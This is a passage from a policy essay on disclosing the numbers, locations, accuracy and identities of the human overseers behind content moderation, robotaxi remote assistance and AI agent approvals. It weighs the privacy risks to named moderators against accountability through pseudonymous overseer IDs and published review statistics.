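Headcounts will matter less as language models take over more of the reviewing. A platform with three Latvian moderators and an accurate model may do better than one with 30 and a poor model. The accuracy figures should then become the most important part of the reports, but they depend on how the platform counts mistakes. If it counts a removal as a mistake only when the user appeals and wins, moderation will seem excellent in a language whose speakers seldom appeal.

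Robotaxi companies could easily publish an equivalent table showing how many assistants work in each country, what licence they hold, which types of request they are certified for, and how often they are wrong. The letters to Markey already contain most of the information on staff numbers by country and licences. One truck company advertises where its assistants work, as FreightWaves' *Bot Auto commits to U.S.-based remote assistance operators* reported, so location can hardly be a valuable secret. But only regulators need exact addresses, and Markey himself has warned that hostile groups might try to seize a control centre.

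Publishing overseers' locations without their error rates could be unfair to staff abroad. Many readers would assume that assistants in the Philippines are worse than those in Michigan, and no one has yet published figures that could test this assumption.

### The danger of naming people

In 2016, a software fault at Facebook exposed the personal profiles of more than 1,000 of its moderators to administrators of groups they had been policing, *The Guardian* reported the following year. About 40 of the moderators worked on counter-terrorism. One of these, an Iraqi-born Irishman, left Ireland and went into hiding for months after finding that people linked to a suspected terrorist group had viewed his profile.

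An assistant who had misdirected a car could also face threats, especially after a child was hurt. Publishing the name would do little for anyone else's safety, because the public cannot retrain the person or suspend their certificate. Focusing on a named person also distracts from the company that wrote the question and designed the screen. Aggregate figures carry much less of this risk, but they can still identify someone. If a platform has only one moderator who works in Polish, colleagues and acquaintances may know who that is. Reporting "fewer than five" would protect the moderator and still show that the coverage is thin.

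Regulators need to be able to identify individual assistants, so that they notice if someone fired for carelessness at one company starts work at another. Nuro told Markey that the Department of Motor Vehicles already reviews its California-based assistants and adds them to its permits, so collecting names is evidently practical.

People directly affected by a decision usually need the overseer's record more than the overseer's name. A company could give each overseer a permanent number and include it in replies to complaints. If overseer 4417 appeared in six complaints about school buses, the regulator could see the pattern and ask the company who the overseer was. An injured cyclist who sues can ask the court to order the company to identify the overseer.

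California goes further by requiring health insurers to name the clinician who refuses a treatment. This is justified because the patient's doctor may need to discuss the case with that clinician, who holds a public licence and chose a profession in which people sign their decisions. The insurer also gives the name only to that doctor rather than publishing it.

### What an AI agent's provider could publish

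For a coding agent whose user approves its actions, most of these questions disappear, since the user knows who the overseer is. What the user doesn't know is how well people in that position usually do. A provider could publish:

- the share of actions, by type, that reach a person at all
- how often people refuse, and how this changes over a long session
- how many planted dangerous actions people catch, with and without a filter
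- how often an action that a person or filter approved later caused damage.

Anthropic has published figures on the first three for its coding agent, including its paid testers' embarrassing results. None of the seven vehicle companies has revealed nearly as much about its assistants. But Anthropic chose what to measure and when to publish it, and it could stop at any time. The last item is the hardest to measure, because providers often cannot see what happens after an agent changes a customer's database.

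When a business uses an agent to handle other people's affairs, it knows more about the oversight than the agent's provider does, because it chooses the approvers and decides how long they get to review a case. If an airline's agent refuses someone a refund, that person would want to know whether a human looked at the case. European law requires companies to disclose more about automation than about the people overseeing it. Under the GDPR, a company must tell people about certain decisions that it makes solely by automated means, but if a person's involvement means a decision is not solely automated, the company need not describe that person. From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require deployers of many high-risk systems to tell people that the system helped to make a decision about them, but not who oversaw it or how qualified that person was.

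Many deployers will want to add that a person reviewed the decision, because customers find this reassuring. They should be allowed to only if they also publish how long such reviews typically take and how often they change the outcome. "A member of our team checked this" means something different if the typical check lasts four seconds and the team has agreed with the software 10,000 times in a row.
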